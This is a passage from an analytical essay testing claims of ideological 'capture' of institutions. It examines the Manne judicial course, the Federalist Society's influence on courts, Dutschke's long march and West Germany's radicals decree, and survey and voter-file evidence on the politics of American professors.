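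The result on agencies has a weakness. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, attenders' votes were already shifting in the three years before they went, so some judges may have signed up because they were becoming more conservative anyway. When the model allows for each judge's own drift over time, or for how many of the judge's colleagues had attended, the earlier trend disappears and an effect of the course remains. But the researchers say they can't fully rule out that the judges were already changing. The result also doesn't hold if the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each judge's year.

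For a broader estimate, they used a sample of cases that other researchers had coded by hand as liberal or conservative. They assumed that the course made judges 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in economic cases, a deliberately low figure. Before attending, judges had cast 54% of their votes in such cases for the liberal side, so the course would have changed about 9% of those votes (5 divided by 54). About 40% of appeals judges attended, which makes the overall shift about 2 points. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for about a tenth of the rise.

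Manne raised money by writing to eleven large companies about antitrust law. Each sent $10,000, but they may have been disappointed with the results. Ash and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study that judges who attended went easier on monopolies. In the final version, they found mostly noisy estimates close to zero, from only about a hundred cases.

Manne's course reached 40% of federal judges in 14 years without needing any vacancies. If 4% of posts changed hands each year, a party that filled every vacancy would need nearly as long to appoint that share of the judges. Appointing a judge changes more than teaching one, but Manne taught judges whom presidents of both parties had already appointed. The course persuaded judges openly, with money from funders with a stake in the outcome. Its success shows that a change in an institution's decisions is poor evidence that anyone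 has replaced its staff.

### The Federalist Society

Republican appointees who took Manne's course were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Law students who felt outnumbered at their universities started it with a conference at Yale in April 1982. The political scientist Steven Teles calls that meeting "intellectually ambitious but organizationally modest" in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The society now has chapters at every accredited American law school and nearly 100,000 members, according to *A structured dataset of the federalist society's public engagements*.

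A typical chapter event is a debate, often with a liberal opponent. According to a founding document quoted in Deseret News, people are easier to persuade if they think the other side has had a fair hearing. The society doesn't bring lawsuits or take positions on policy. Most members favour originalism, the view that judges should interpret the Constitution's words as the public understood them when they became law.

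Amanda Hollis-Brusky, another political scientist, explains in *Ideas with Consequences* (2015) how such an organisation can affect the law without taking official positions. She treats it as a network in which students meet professors and judges through a chapter, and some go on to clerk for a judge, helping with research and drafting for a year or so. Former clerks move into government, universities and the courts, where they can help younger members get similar jobs. Members also write the scholarship that friendly judges cite when they overturn a precedent. Once a judge is appointed, the network becomes an audience whose approval matters, and members told Hollis-Brusky that they wanted to keep justices "in check".

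Conservatives had reason to worry about how Republican appointees would rule. Republican presidents had appointed John Paul Stevens, Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter to the Supreme Court, and in 1992 all four voted to preserve the constitutional right to abortion. "No more Souters" became a Republican slogan. Involvement in the Federalist Society helped presidents predict how a nominee would rule, and the society's leaders became unofficial gatekeepers.

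Accounts differ on how far they controlled nominations. Komatsu and Collins (2025) write in *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices* that Donald Trump "essentially outsourced" his first-term choices to Leonard Leo, then the society's executive vice president. Ilya Shapiro, a longtime member, replies in the Washington Examiner's *The state of the conservative legal movement is strong* that the society has never had a committee or programme for recommending judges, and that Don McGahn, the White House counsel, ran the process. Both accounts can be true if Leo gave advice as an individual and McGahn took it. Trump says he used the society "as a recommending source on judges".

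### Influence or selection

Komatsu and Collins examined nearly 25,000 votes by Supreme Court justices between 1986 and 2022. They counted seven justices as affiliated with the Federalist Society: Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Their statistical model estimates how likely a justice is to vote conservatively and how much the justice's votes vary. Controlling for a measure of each justice's ideology, they found that affiliated justices were 9.5 percentage points more likely than other justices to cast a conservative vote, and that they voted more consistently. Among Republican appointees alone, the gap in likelihood was 11 points.

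This doesn't separate the society's influence on justices from presidents' selection of them. The model compares different justices, while the Manne study followed the same judges before and after the course. If presidents use affiliation to find the most reliable conservatives, affiliated justices will vote more conservatively even if the society never changes anyone's mind. A measure of ideology can correct for this only if it captures everything presidents knew about the nominees, which is unlikely.

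The comparison group is also a problem because, apart from Kennedy and Souter, every unaffiliated Republican appointee in the data joined the Court before the society existed. The 11-point gap is therefore partly generational, since Republicans were choosing justices much more carefully by the 2000s. The definition of affiliation is also broad. The researchers explain in Salon (2025) that it can include people who attend events without claiming membership. Shapiro calls Roberts's connection to the society tenuous, and with only seven affiliated justices, one doubtful case can affect the result.

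In their article, Komatsu and Collins call their work descriptive and leave the cause of the pattern to later research. Komatsu is less careful in UMass Amherst's *Sweeping Analysis of Votes Shows Distinct Pattern*, where he credits the society with great success "in ensuring that the Supreme Court reflects its values". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that affiliation is a good predictor of how a justice will vote, which is all a president needs from it when choosing a nominee.

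Other research suggests that appointments matter a great deal but don't fully explain the Court's decisions. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, compare those decisions with public opinion in surveys. They attribute a sharp move to the right between 2020 and 2021 to Barrett replacing Ginsburg. The Court moved back somewhat in 2023, after the public backlash against its decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, although the same justice was still at its ideological centre.

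### The break with Leo

Trump's alliance with the society ended publicly in May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs. On social media, he called Leo a "sleazebag" and complained of the society's "bad advice" on nominations, although none of the judges on that court had ties to the society, according to the Washington Examiner. The quarrel had started earlier. Trump wanted judges who would support his presidency, but the society had helped him find judges who shared its legal philosophy. Many of its leading figures had refused to help him overturn the 2020 election, and in April 2025 all three of his Supreme Court appointees had joined an order blocking the deportation of alleged gang members.

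His later nominees were more conventional than his language suggested. By Shapiro's count in mid-2025, all but one had typical conservative backgrounds, such as working for a state attorney general. The exception was Emil Bove, Trump's former criminal defence lawyer, whom the Senate confirmed to an appeals court that July.

The Senate confirmed Trump's 300th judge across both terms on 2 December 2026. Global Rift's *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More* (2026) identifies him as Jesus Osete, aged 35, who will sit on a trial court in Missouri. Ronald Reagan holds the record with 383. Trump appointed 234 judges in his first term and 66 in just over 22 months of his second. The federal judiciary has 870 posts, according to Wyner's *Tracking Trump's Judicial Nominees*, so Trump filled nearly 7% of them a year in his first term, when he inherited about a hundred vacancies,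 but only about 4% a year in his second. Global Rift attributes the slowdown mainly to a lack of retirements.

With 4% of judges leaving each year, a president who fills every vacancy replaces about 15% of them in a four-year term. The political change can be smaller, because many of the judges who leave were already on the president's side. For example, Balls and Strikes' *Here Are the Last Judicial Nominees Trump Wants Confirmed Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that one more confirmation would give Trump's appointees six of the eleven seats on the Eighth Circuit, a Midwestern appeals court that Republican appointees already dominated.

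The movement also depends on elections it can't control. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and will be able to block nominees when they take over on 3 January. Republicans hurried to confirm judges before then. McNeil (2026), in *A guide to judicial nominations for the rest of 2026*, counted 24 pending nominees on 9 November, and at least 13 were still waiting for a committee vote on 1 December. Losing an election can stop new appointments, but judges the Senate has already confirmed can stay for life.

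### An open campaign and its defence

Little of this depended on secrecy. In January 1980 the Washington Post reported on the corporate money behind Manne's course. Trump published a list of possible Supreme Court nominees during the 2016 campaign, and 26% of his voters in exit polls named court appointments as the most important factor in their vote, according to *How Trump's 300 judges 'cement his legacy'* (Merica and Dent, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the AEI gave Alito its highest honour and announced it on its website. The exceptions include gifts and holidays from wealthy conservatives that reporters later found Thomas and Alito had accepted. But presidents knew about judges' ties to the society's network and chose them for that reason.

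Defenders say the movement responded to existing liberal dominance. The society's founders described a legal profession under "a form of orthodox liberal ideology", and Deseret News reports that liberal theories still prevail in law schools. In the defenders' view, conservatives built a forum where both sides could speak, and won because their arguments improved with practice. Teles partly agreed, concluding in 2008 that the society had brought competition into the profession but had not yet created a new establishment.

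This explains why conservatives organised and is a fair reply to anyone who objects to the organising itself. It doesn't show that liberals had captured the profession, since law schools could have become liberal through the self-selection Hayek described. It also doesn't settle whether the movement has captured the Supreme Court. The Court has delivered much of what the movement wanted on abortion, guns, affirmative action and the powers of federal agencies. These decisions would count as capture only if they also served the movement instead of the law, which is hard to judge because the Court itself decides what the law means.

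A better test is whether the justices follow their stated method when it produces results the movement dislikes. Gorsuch did in 2020, when he wrote the Court's opinion that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees because its words cover them. Michael Luttig, a conservative former judge, thinks the Court failed the test in 2024, when it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution. He said originalism was now "employed only when it suits the court's purposes".

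## West Germany, 1967 to 1990: Dutschke's slogan and what followed

Rudi Dutschke, who gave the long march its name, hoped for a revolution that would abolish many of the institutions his followers were to enter, whereas the American conservative lawyers wanted to fill the federal courts and keep them. Dutschke grew up in East Germany, refused military service there, and moved to West Berlin a few days before the Wall went up in August 1961. By 1967 he was the best-known speaker of the Socialist German Student Union (SDS), once the student wing of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). The SPD had broken with the SDS in 1961 because the group was moving too far to the left.

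The SDS grew from 1,200 members in autumn 1966 to 2,500 a year later (Ahlberg 1968, *Die politische Konzeption des Sozialistischen Deutschen Studentenbundes*). West Germany had about 280,000 students, so fewer than one in a hundred belonged. The jump came after 2 June 1967, when a West Berlin policeman shot and killed Benno Ohnesorg, a student, at a protest against the Shah of Iran.

Many students distrusted the state because of the people who worked for it. *„1968“ und die externalisierte Revolution* recounts that most careers in the judiciary had continued after the Nazi period. Hans Globke, who had written a commentary on the Nuremberg race laws, had run the chancellor's office, and in 1966 Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a former member of the Nazi party, became chancellor.

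### A revolution that would take decades

Dutschke explained his slogan in a recorded discussion, which Buden quotes in *To Make the Long March Short*. He called revolution "a long, complicated process" in which people themselves had to change. Argument and direct action would make small groups politically aware, first in the universities, then in schools and technical colleges, and finally in factories. The process would succeed when most of the population stopped accepting the existing order. He didn't think students could make the revolution by themselves, or that it could happen in Germany alone.

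Dutschke gave a similar account in an interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, describing demonstrations as a preliminary stage in making people aware (German History in Documents and Images, *Rudi Dutschke Demands the Expropriation of the Springer Press Empire*, 1967). In the German transcript, he said he hoped to convince junior and middle-ranking union officials that workers and students had the same interests. He wanted to expropriate Axel Springer's company, which dominated the West Berlin press, rather than place sympathetic journalists there.

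His other writings are even harder to reconcile with a career in government. His 1968 essay *Die Widersprüche des Spätkapitalismus* describes the civil service and the army as parasitic groups that a revolution would have to dissolve and smash. In the *Organisationsreferat*, a paper for the SDS conference of September 1967, he and Hans-Jürgen Krahl looked for an alternative to a Leninist party and imagined urban guerrillas based at the university.

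One passage does fit the later suspicion of infiltration. In *Studenter og politikk*, a speech he gave in Oslo in March 1968, Dutschke suggested that a young engineer in a rocket factory could draw a salary while undermining the system, and could turn to sabotage if the situation became dangerous. This would have been covert infiltration, since no employer would knowingly hire such a person. But he recommended it publicly, and most of the speech was about building a counter-university where students, apprentices and employees would study together. He described building it as a long-term task aimed at overthrowing the existing society.

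A month later, a young anti-communist shot Dutschke in the head. He survived, but died of the after-effects in December 1979, aged 39, according to Jacobin's *Rudi Dutschke's Internationalism Is Still a Subversive Creed*.

### Mao's march and Marcuse's version

The slogan alludes to the Chinese Red Army's Long March of 1934 and 1935, a retreat from encirclement that lasted about a year. Buden notes that fewer than 7,000 of the 100,000 soldiers who set out reached the end. The retreat was an odd model for a patient advance through institutions, but Mao turned it into a story of survival and recruitment, which was the version Western students knew.

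Many writers trace the slogan to Gramsci's war of position instead. In an article on MR Online, Daniel Frost tested this by looking up names in the indexes of Dutschke's published diaries and of the biography by his wife, Gretchen. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács appears 25 times, Che Guevara 15 times and Mao 10 times. Gramsci does not appear at all. An index is a crude measure, since people can absorb an idea without writing down its author, and translations of Gramsci were available in German before English. But the count fits what else Frost reports. Dutschke planned a doctoral thesis comparing Asian and European paths to socialism, and he and the Chilean Gaston Salvatore published Guevara's call for "two, three, many Vietnams" in German. The resemblance between the slogan and Gramsci's idea is not enough to show that one came from the other.

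Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher in California whom student radicals admired, made the idea more practical. In 1971 he told Dutschke that he thought it was the only effective way forward. In *Counterrevolution and Revolt* (1972), he defined it as working against established institutions while working within them. That included "doing the job" properly, in teaching, programming computers, using the mass media or organising production. Radicals would also build counter-institutions, above all their own media. Marcuse admitted that the existing ones were weak and short of money, and said they had to become good enough to compete.

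Marcuse said that "boring from within" was not enough. American critics tend to pass over this. *The Two Souls of Marcuse's One-Dimensional Man* (Kimball, 2022), for example, describes the method as insinuation and infiltration. A more serious difficulty is that a radical who learns to run a school well may come to care about running schools. Marcuse told people to preserve their own consciousness while working with others, but he didn't explain how they could keep doing so for thirty years.

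### Dahrendorf's objection

In the discussion that Buden quotes, the liberal sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf told Dutschke that a theory of revolution with a timescale of decades becomes "irrefutable", because if the revolution hasn't come after ten years, its supporters can always reply that the march is a long one. Dahrendorf also thought that West Germany was not in a revolutionary situation and that revolutionaries there were comical figures. He believed the country had the conditions for reform and that people should use them.

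To answer him, a supporter would have to say in advance what should happen by when, and what would count as failure. As with any claim of capture, it would help to count the posts radicals held and the decisions they changed. It would also help to show that the radicals in those posts still wanted a revolution. Dutschke's account does imply an order of events that others can check. Political awareness was supposed to spread from students to workers, so support for revolutionary politics in the factories should have grown during the 1970s, but it hardly did. The German Communist Party (DKP), the largest of the communist organisations, won 0.3% of the vote in both the 1972 and the 1976 federal elections. Dutschke disliked the DKP's loyalty to Moscow and East Berlin, so its failure was not strictly his, but no other revolutionary group did better.

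The same objection applies to people who fear a long march. If they treat every year without a revolution as evidence of the radicals' patience, nothing can show that their warning was mistaken.

### Schelsky's warning and the radicals decree

The conservative sociologist Helmut Schelsky published the best-known German version of this warning in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 10 December 1971. He described the long march as a strategy for conquering the political system. Radicals who had failed on the streets, he argued, would use posts in education and the media to discredit the values and procedures of constitutional democracy. Schelsky was right that some radicals talked this way, but most of the students of 1968 had barely started work, so he was predicting capture when there was still little of it to observe.

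Seven weeks later, on 28 January 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, and the heads of the state governments agreed on what became known as the radicals decree. Hamburg had already announced a similar policy in November, so Schelsky's essay can't have started the process. The decree reaffirmed that civil servants must actively support the constitution, and it treated membership of an organisation with anti-constitutional aims as grounds for doubting that a person would do so. Authorities then began routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about applicants. Most schoolteachers were civil servants, as were many postal and railway workers. Critics called the policy a *Berufsverbot*, a ban on practising one's profession, because teachers whom the state rejected had few other places to work.

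According to the figures that historians and former applicants usually cite, the authorities had checked about 3.5 million people by 1991, when Bavaria became the last state to end routine inquiries. They opened about 11,000 proceedings, refused about 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 260 people who already had posts. The low rate of refusal, about one for every 2,800 checks, could mean that few radicals wanted state jobs, or that many didn't apply because they expected to be refused. Nobody counted the people who stayed away, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether radicals were attempting a long march through the state, or whether the decree stopped them.

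The intelligence service also overestimated its opponents. In 1974 the DKP's youth organisation claimed 29,000 members, and the service estimated 13,000. The true figure that February was 8,242, according to van Hüllen's *Die West-68er und ihr „Marsch durch die Institutionen“*, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats.

Dorothea Vogt, who taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony, took her case to the European Court of Human Rights. The state had made her a permanent civil servant in 1979 and later dismissed her for her work for the DKP, which was a legal party. In 1995 the court ruled by ten votes to nine that this had violated her freedom of expression and association. Nobody had accused her of indoctrinating pupils, and her superiors had been satisfied with her teaching. The state had evidence of her political allegiance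 and her post, but none that they had changed any decision. The ruling was narrow, since Vogt already had a permanent post. In 1986 the court had rejected complaints from two teachers on probation, one of them an official of the far-right National Democratic Party, because it saw those cases as about access to the civil service.

Some state governments have since reconsidered. In 2016 Lower Saxony's parliament called the decree an inglorious chapter in the state's history and created a commissioner to examine what had happened to those affected. Historians at Heidelberg University studied Baden-Württemberg's files and found nearly 700,000 checks but only about 200 refusals. In January 2023 the state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, wrote in an open letter that it had been wrong to place a whole generation under suspicion, and expressed regret to those who had suffered unjustly. He did not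 offer everyone compensation, and he still thought the state was entitled to defend itself against enemies of the constitution. Kretschmann had belonged to a Maoist group as a student and had nearly lost his chance to teach. He later became a Green on the conservative side of his party.

### Where the radicals went

The SDS was the organisation most likely to direct a march, but it broke up in 1970, less than three years after Dutschke's slogan became public, and no longer existed when its members were looking for jobs. Ahlberg had described some of the resources it might have used. A school pupils' organisation with 800 to 1,000 members supplied recruits, and sympathetic lecturers represented the SDS's interests on university committees. But the SDS's leaders could hardly manage its growth. In July 1967 the national executive warned that the Berlin group, which had 200 members, would fall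 apart if it admitted another 100.

The communist groups that followed attracted more people. Van Hüllen estimates that about 80,000 young people had their political upbringing in them during the 1970s. West Germany had roughly half a million schoolteachers by 1980, so even if all 80,000 had become teachers, they would have made up only about a sixth of the profession. Membership also turned over completely about every five years, partly because of the groups' rigid discipline, so someone who joined at 19 had typically left before getting a first permanent job.

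Van Hüllen has no sympathy for the radicals, which makes his doubts about a planned march more telling. He points out that hardly any prominent leaders of 1968 reached high political or administrative office, and that they tended to stay around the universities. Former radicals did hold several posts in the federal cabinet of 1998. Gerhard Schröder, the chancellor, came from the Marxist wing of the SPD's youth organisation, and Joschka Fischer, the Green foreign minister, had fought the police in Frankfurt in the 1970s. Three other ministers had Maoist, Stalinist or Trotskyist pasts. But there are no statistics linking membership of these groups to later careers, and a list of famous names leaves out the people who did not rise to prominence or lost interest. According to Der Spiegel, sixteen veterans of 1968 who met near Bremen at about the age of fifty asked, among other things, why so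 few of them were still politically active. The historian Norbert Frei, whom Bührer (2019) quotes in *Alte und neue Deutungskämpfe um „1968“*, called the German 1968 over-commented and under-researched.

The best-documented covert influence in West German public life came from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Van Hüllen describes how it cultivated journalists and other opinion-formers of the 1968 generation and recruited some of them as agents. The operation had a foreign state's money and professional handlers behind it, and it served East Berlin's interests. It shows that infiltration was possible, but it isn't evidence that Dutschke's followers practised it.

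### The marchers and the institutions

The Greens are the clearest case of radicals entering an institution together. Dutschke was a delegate-elect to their founding congress when he died. In 1983 the party won 5.6% of the vote and entered the federal parliament. Its members feared that office would change them, so the party required its members of parliament to hand over their seats halfway through the term. Some refused, and the party had dropped the rule by 1991. Fischer became environment minister in Hesse in 1985, and in 1999, as foreign minister, he defended German participation in the bombing of Yugoslavia to a party that had grown partly out of the peace movement. Thomas Schmid, who had belonged to the same radical group in Frankfurt as Fischer, became editor of *Die Welt*, a Springer newspaper. Radicals also founded their own daily, *die tageszeitung*, in 1979, the kind of competitive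 counter-institution Marcuse had asked for.

Buden argues that the marchers changed society's values but left capitalism and the state largely as they were. He credits the movement with wider acceptance of women's and minority rights, environmental awareness, looser sexual morality and the freedom to criticise teachers. But it didn't free workers from exploitation, and its members were "a quietly spoken and modestly critical companion to history" while others cut back the welfare state. He thinks liberals gained most from the strategy, and the former rebels ended up guarding institutions they had meant to transform. Gramsci would probably have recognised this as *trasformismo*, his term for the absorption of opponents into the ruling order.

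The timing makes the first half of this argument doubtful. The polling institute Emnid regularly asked West Germans what mattered most in bringing up children. The share who chose independence and free will rose from about 31% in 1964 to about 45% in 1972, before the students of 1968 could have run many schools or newsrooms. Parliament decriminalised sex between adult men in 1969, under Kiesinger. Brandt, who promised more democracy that autumn, had spent the Nazi years in exile and was, as *Das Parlament* puts it, by no means a 68er. The historian Ulrich Herbert stresses in *Reform und Revolte* that similar protests broke out in nearly all developed Western countries, for reasons that differed by country. Generational change and open persuasion could account for much of the shift in values. The protests may have sped it up, but they could have done so without the protesters gaining control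 of institutions.

Surveys of politicians don't show a generation moving left together either. Russell Dalton's *Generational Change in Elite Political Beliefs* (1987) compared older and younger members of Western Europe's political elites and found growing ideological polarisation. Such a comparison can't fully separate the effects of generation from those of age or show who influenced whom. Still, a successful march by the left should have made the young elite's views more uniform, at least in the institutions the left had reached.

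Buden's claim that the institutions changed the marchers is better supported, by the examples of Fischer, Schmid and the Greens' abandoned rule. But these examples involve people who rose, and people who adapt are more likely to be promoted. A former Maoist who kept her convictions and taught in the same school for thirty years would appear in neither Buden's account nor van Hüllen's list of ministers. The right has also borrowed from the same generation. The sociologist Thomas Wagner, whose work zu Klampen (2025) cites, finds the SDS's methods of provocation in the protests of the Identitarians, a far-right youth movement.

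## American universities, 1969 to 2026: capture, self-selection or something else

In the United States, Dutschke's phrase became an explanation for left-wing professors. Kimball (2001), who edits the conservative journal *The New Criterion*, argued in *The Long March* that the radicals of the 1960s lost the political contest but won the cultural one. He restated this thesis in PJ Media's *The Long March* (2018). He wrote that free elections make revolution almost unthinkable in a democracy, so radicals turned to culture and morals. He measured their success "not in toppled governments but in shattered values", and said their outlook had spread through college curricula, churches, museums, the media and the courts.

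The activist Christopher Rufo described a more definite route in *America's Cultural Revolution* (2023). He follows four people: Marcuse, who had endorsed Dutschke's strategy; Angela Davis, a communist philosopher who studied with Marcuse; Paulo Freire, a Brazilian Marxist whose theory of teaching became popular in American education schools; and Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor. Bell's work led to critical race theory, which examines how apparently colour-blind laws can perpetuate racial inequality. According to *You Say You Want a Counter-Revolution*, a sympathetic review in the Washington Free Beacon, their disciples entered the universities, then the teachers' colleges and finally the administrative state. The Claremont Review of Books reports Rufo's claim that half of the most active members of the Weathermen, a militant group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, found jobs in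 education.

The strongest version of the claim requires only that radicals get some posts, help choose their successors, and teach students who take the ideas into schools, companies and government. Most professors don't have to be Marxists, and liberals who disagree with the radicals may help them. In 1985 Elena Kagan, then a student editor of the Harvard Law Review and later a Supreme Court justice, asked Bell for four fictional stories about the permanence of racism, which became the foreword to an issue of the journal. The Free Beacon's reviewer thinks decisions of this kind made fringe ideas respectable.

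### Scattered changes or one plan

In *How to Make a Semi-Fascist Party* (2022), the liberal columnist Jonathan Chait objected to a similar story he heard at a conference of National Conservatives, a faction of the American right. He agreed that values on race and gender had moved left since Barack Obama's second term, and that popular culture and big companies had turned against Trump. But he thought the speakers had built a fantasy of persecution from "isolated strands of reality", ignoring Trump's part in provoking the reaction and signs of moderation, such as the Democrats' choice of their most moderate candidate in 2020.

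Reviewers of Rufo's book found the same fault in its history. He can connect Marcuse to Davis, but his main link between Freire and Bell, according to The New Republic's *Christopher Rufo's Troubling Path to Power*, is that both were at Harvard in 1969, a few blocks apart. The Bulwark's *Chris Rufo's Dreams of an Anti-Woke Revolution* checked his claim that Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 article on intersectionality, the theory of overlapping forms of discrimination, continued Davis's work. The article cites Davis once and a book by bell hooks, who wasn't a Marxist, four times. The Bulwark's reviewer, who dislikes much of what Rufo attacks, lists other causes of the change, including the Iraq war, the 2008 financial crash, social media and Trump's election.

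American Affairs' *The Long March of the Anti-Woke*, also by an opponent of the new progressivism, dates the movement's spread through American institutions to the mid-2010s and stresses its speed. Anyone who dates the march from about 1970 has to explain why so much happened more than forty years later. Rufo answers that the revolution built up out of sight. That could be true, but it is open to Dahrendorf's objection to Dutschke that a theory with such a long timescale can explain any delay.

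### What professors say and how they register

The longest record of professors' politics combines two series of surveys. The Carnegie Commission surveyed more than 100,000 full-time professors in 1969 and repeated the survey until 1984, and the Higher Education Research Institute (HERI) at UCLA has run a similar one since 1989. Magness and Waugh, in *The Hyperpoliticization of Higher Ed*, report that 44.7% of professors called themselves liberal or far left in 1969, and 44.8% in 1998. By 2016–17, 59.8% did, and the far left had grown from 4.2% in 1992 to 11.5%, about the same share as all conservatives combined.

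The long flat stretch is a problem for Kimball, whose book came out in 2001. Someone who was 20 in 1968 turned 50 in 1998, an age at which professors have a lot of say over appointments, yet faculty as a whole described themselves as no more liberal than in 1969. The rise came as that generation began to retire. Kimball could reply that he was writing mostly about the humanities, or that "liberal" meant something more radical by 1998. A defender of Rufo could add that the radicals' students, rather than the radicals themselves, produced the later rise, but that claim would need evidence about who appointed whom.

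Many more studies cover recent years, and their results differ widely. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 of them for Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of views on campus. Since 2012, researchers have reported from 2 to 82 liberals for every conservative. The most careful and comprehensive surveys tend to find the smallest imbalance, and many of the others cover a single elite university.

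The ratios also leave out faculty who aren't classed as Democrats or Republicans. A study of Yale classed 66% of its faculty as Democrats and 1.8% as Republicans, a ratio of 37 to 1, but nearly a third belonged to neither party or had no known affiliation.

Another problem with surveys is that most professors don't answer them. A 2024 survey of 55 leading universities by the free-speech group FIRE had a response rate of 5.6%. In an older survey, the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons interviewed people who hadn't replied and found them slightly more conservative than those who had. HERI weighted its 2016–17 results to represent the country's full-time undergraduate teachers, but too few colleges took part in 2022–23 for it to do so again. That year, 56% of respondents identified as liberal or far left, but because the figure is unweighted, it isn't safe to conclude that the share has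 fallen.

Voter records avoid the problem of non-response. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched salary lists to voter files for 33 flagships, the leading public universities of their states. At the average flagship, 41% of faculty were Democrats, 12% were Republicans, 18% had no party and 29% weren't registered to vote. Democrats outnumbered Republicans at every flagship studied except the University of Wyoming. These records also have limits, since foreign professors can't vote, matching by name sometimes fails, and party registration is a weak measure of how far left or right someone is.

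Every source shows large political differences between fields. In Baum and colleagues' data, Democrats make up 35% of engineering faculty and 63% of historians, and Republicans make up no more than 15% of any field. Shaw and Siddiqi cite a study of registered voters at top universities that found 42 Democrats per Republican in anthropology and 27 in sociology, but only 3 in economics. The gap between fields is old, but the sciences used to be right of centre. AEI's *Partisan Professors* cites a 1968 study in which most botanists, geologists, mathematicians and engineers called themselves conservative.

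The most recent trend runs the other way, at least in party registration. *Politics of the professoriate* (Chin, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) tracked every professor in one state's public university system from 2014 to 2024. Among those registered to vote, the Democratic share fell by about 7 percentage points to 45%, the Republican share fell by about 4, and the unaffiliated share rose by about 11. Most of the change came from differences between the professors who joined and those who left. Professors who don't register as Democrats may still be on the left, so this is weak evidence about their ideas, but it doesn't look like one party is increasing its control of the faculty.

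### Why conservatives are scarce

Gross and another sociologist, Ethan Fosse, made the best-known case for self-selection. Using national surveys from 1974 to 2008, they found in 2012 that a few characteristics accounted for about 43% of the political gap between professors and other Americans. Professors had more education, had incomes that were low for that education, were less likely to be conservative Protestants, and were more tolerant of controversial ideas. To explain the rest, they suggested that academic work had gained a political reputation, much as nursing gained a reputation as women's work. Conservative students who never consider an academic career because of that reputation won't appear in counts of rejected applicants.

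Students already sort themselves by politics. Acton, Cook and Ugalde Araya estimate that a student would pay up to $2,617 more a year to attend a college where the share of political opponents was 10 percentage points lower. At the flagship university that Baum and colleagues studied in detail, liberal students took more courses with Democratic instructors, and the pattern was more than twice as strong in advanced courses as in introductory ones. But self-selection explains a stable imbalance better than a sudden rise. It can account for the years after 1998 only if academia became less attractive to conservatives. That is plausible. Chin and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 48% of Republicans thought professors acted in the public interest, compared with 83% of Democrats.

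Bias in hiring is the main rival explanation, and many professors admit to it. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump advocacy group, cites a 2021 report by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann in which 40% of academics would oppose hiring a Trump supporter. It also cites a survey of social psychologists in which 38% showed support for penalising conservative job applicants. But the psychologists answered on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and Magness and Waugh note that a substantial share chose the midpoint, "somewhat". The 40% figure is also limited to Trump supporters, a narrower group than conservatives.

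The effect of such attitudes depends on how a department votes on candidates. Suppose each member of a five-person committee has a 40% chance of opposing a candidate because of the candidate's politics. Under majority rule, the committee will reject the candidate on those grounds about 32% of the time. If any member can veto, the chance of rejection rises to about 92%. Both figures apply only if the committee knows the candidate's politics, which is more likely in political theory than in chemistry.

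Left-wing prejudice can do more damage in universities than right-wing prejudice even if it is no stronger. Magness and Waugh cite a study of philosophers in which left-leaning respondents were only slightly less willing than right-leaning ones to hire an ideological opponent. But there are so few conservatives in philosophy that their prejudices keep out hardly anyone.

Few experiments have tested whether people act on what they tell pollsters. Fosse, Gross and Joseph Ma emailed directors of graduate study at leading American departments, posing as prospective students. Some of the emails mentioned work for John McCain's or Obama's presidential campaign. The directors' replies showed no clear bias against students who mentioned McCain. However, even a biased director could easily send a polite reply, and the experiment didn't test admissions or appointments. Magness and Waugh point to a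 study of law professors, which found that conservatives got jobs at lower-ranked schools than liberals with similar publication records. This is consistent with bias, although such comparisons can miss differences in where people apply and what they write about.

A third possibility is that professors moved left along with other educated people. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market group, rejects this because the way students and the general public described their own politics changed little over the period. But the general public is the wrong comparison for people with doctorates. The Pew Research Center, using ten questions about political values, found that the share of Americans with postgraduate education who gave consistently liberal answers rose from 7% in 1994 to 31% in 2015. Pew measured opinions rather than the labels people choose for themselves,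 so its trend can't be subtracted from the one for professors, but it shows that other highly educated people also moved left. That shift doesn't explain the whole imbalance. Baum and colleagues found that the Democratic share of flagship faculty was still 6.3 points higher on average than that of college-educated voters in the same state.

### How much turnover can explain

The replacement formula shows what hiring alone would have had to do. Solving it for the intake share gives

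h = (s(t) − s0·(1 − r)^t) / (1 − (1 − r)^t)

Here s0 is 44.8%, s(t) is 59.8% and t is 18 years, from 1998 to 2016. About 5.5% of all tenured and tenure-track faculty leave each year. Tenured professors probably leave less often, so 3% and 4% are reasonable annual rates to assume for them. HERI's figures also cover full-time teachers without tenure, so the results are approximate.

| Turnover rate | Intake share needed to reach 59.8% | Share reached if 60% of recruits are liberal |
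|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 51% |
| 4% | 74% | 53% |
| 5.5% | 68% | 55% |

Turnover could therefore explain the whole 15-point rise, but only if between two thirds and four fifths of new professors were liberal or far left for 18 years. If 60% were, turnover would explain between six and ten points. HERI had already found nearly the same result in 2013–14. If the rise was complete by then, the share of new professors who were liberal or far left would need to have been a few points higher for turnover to explain all of it.

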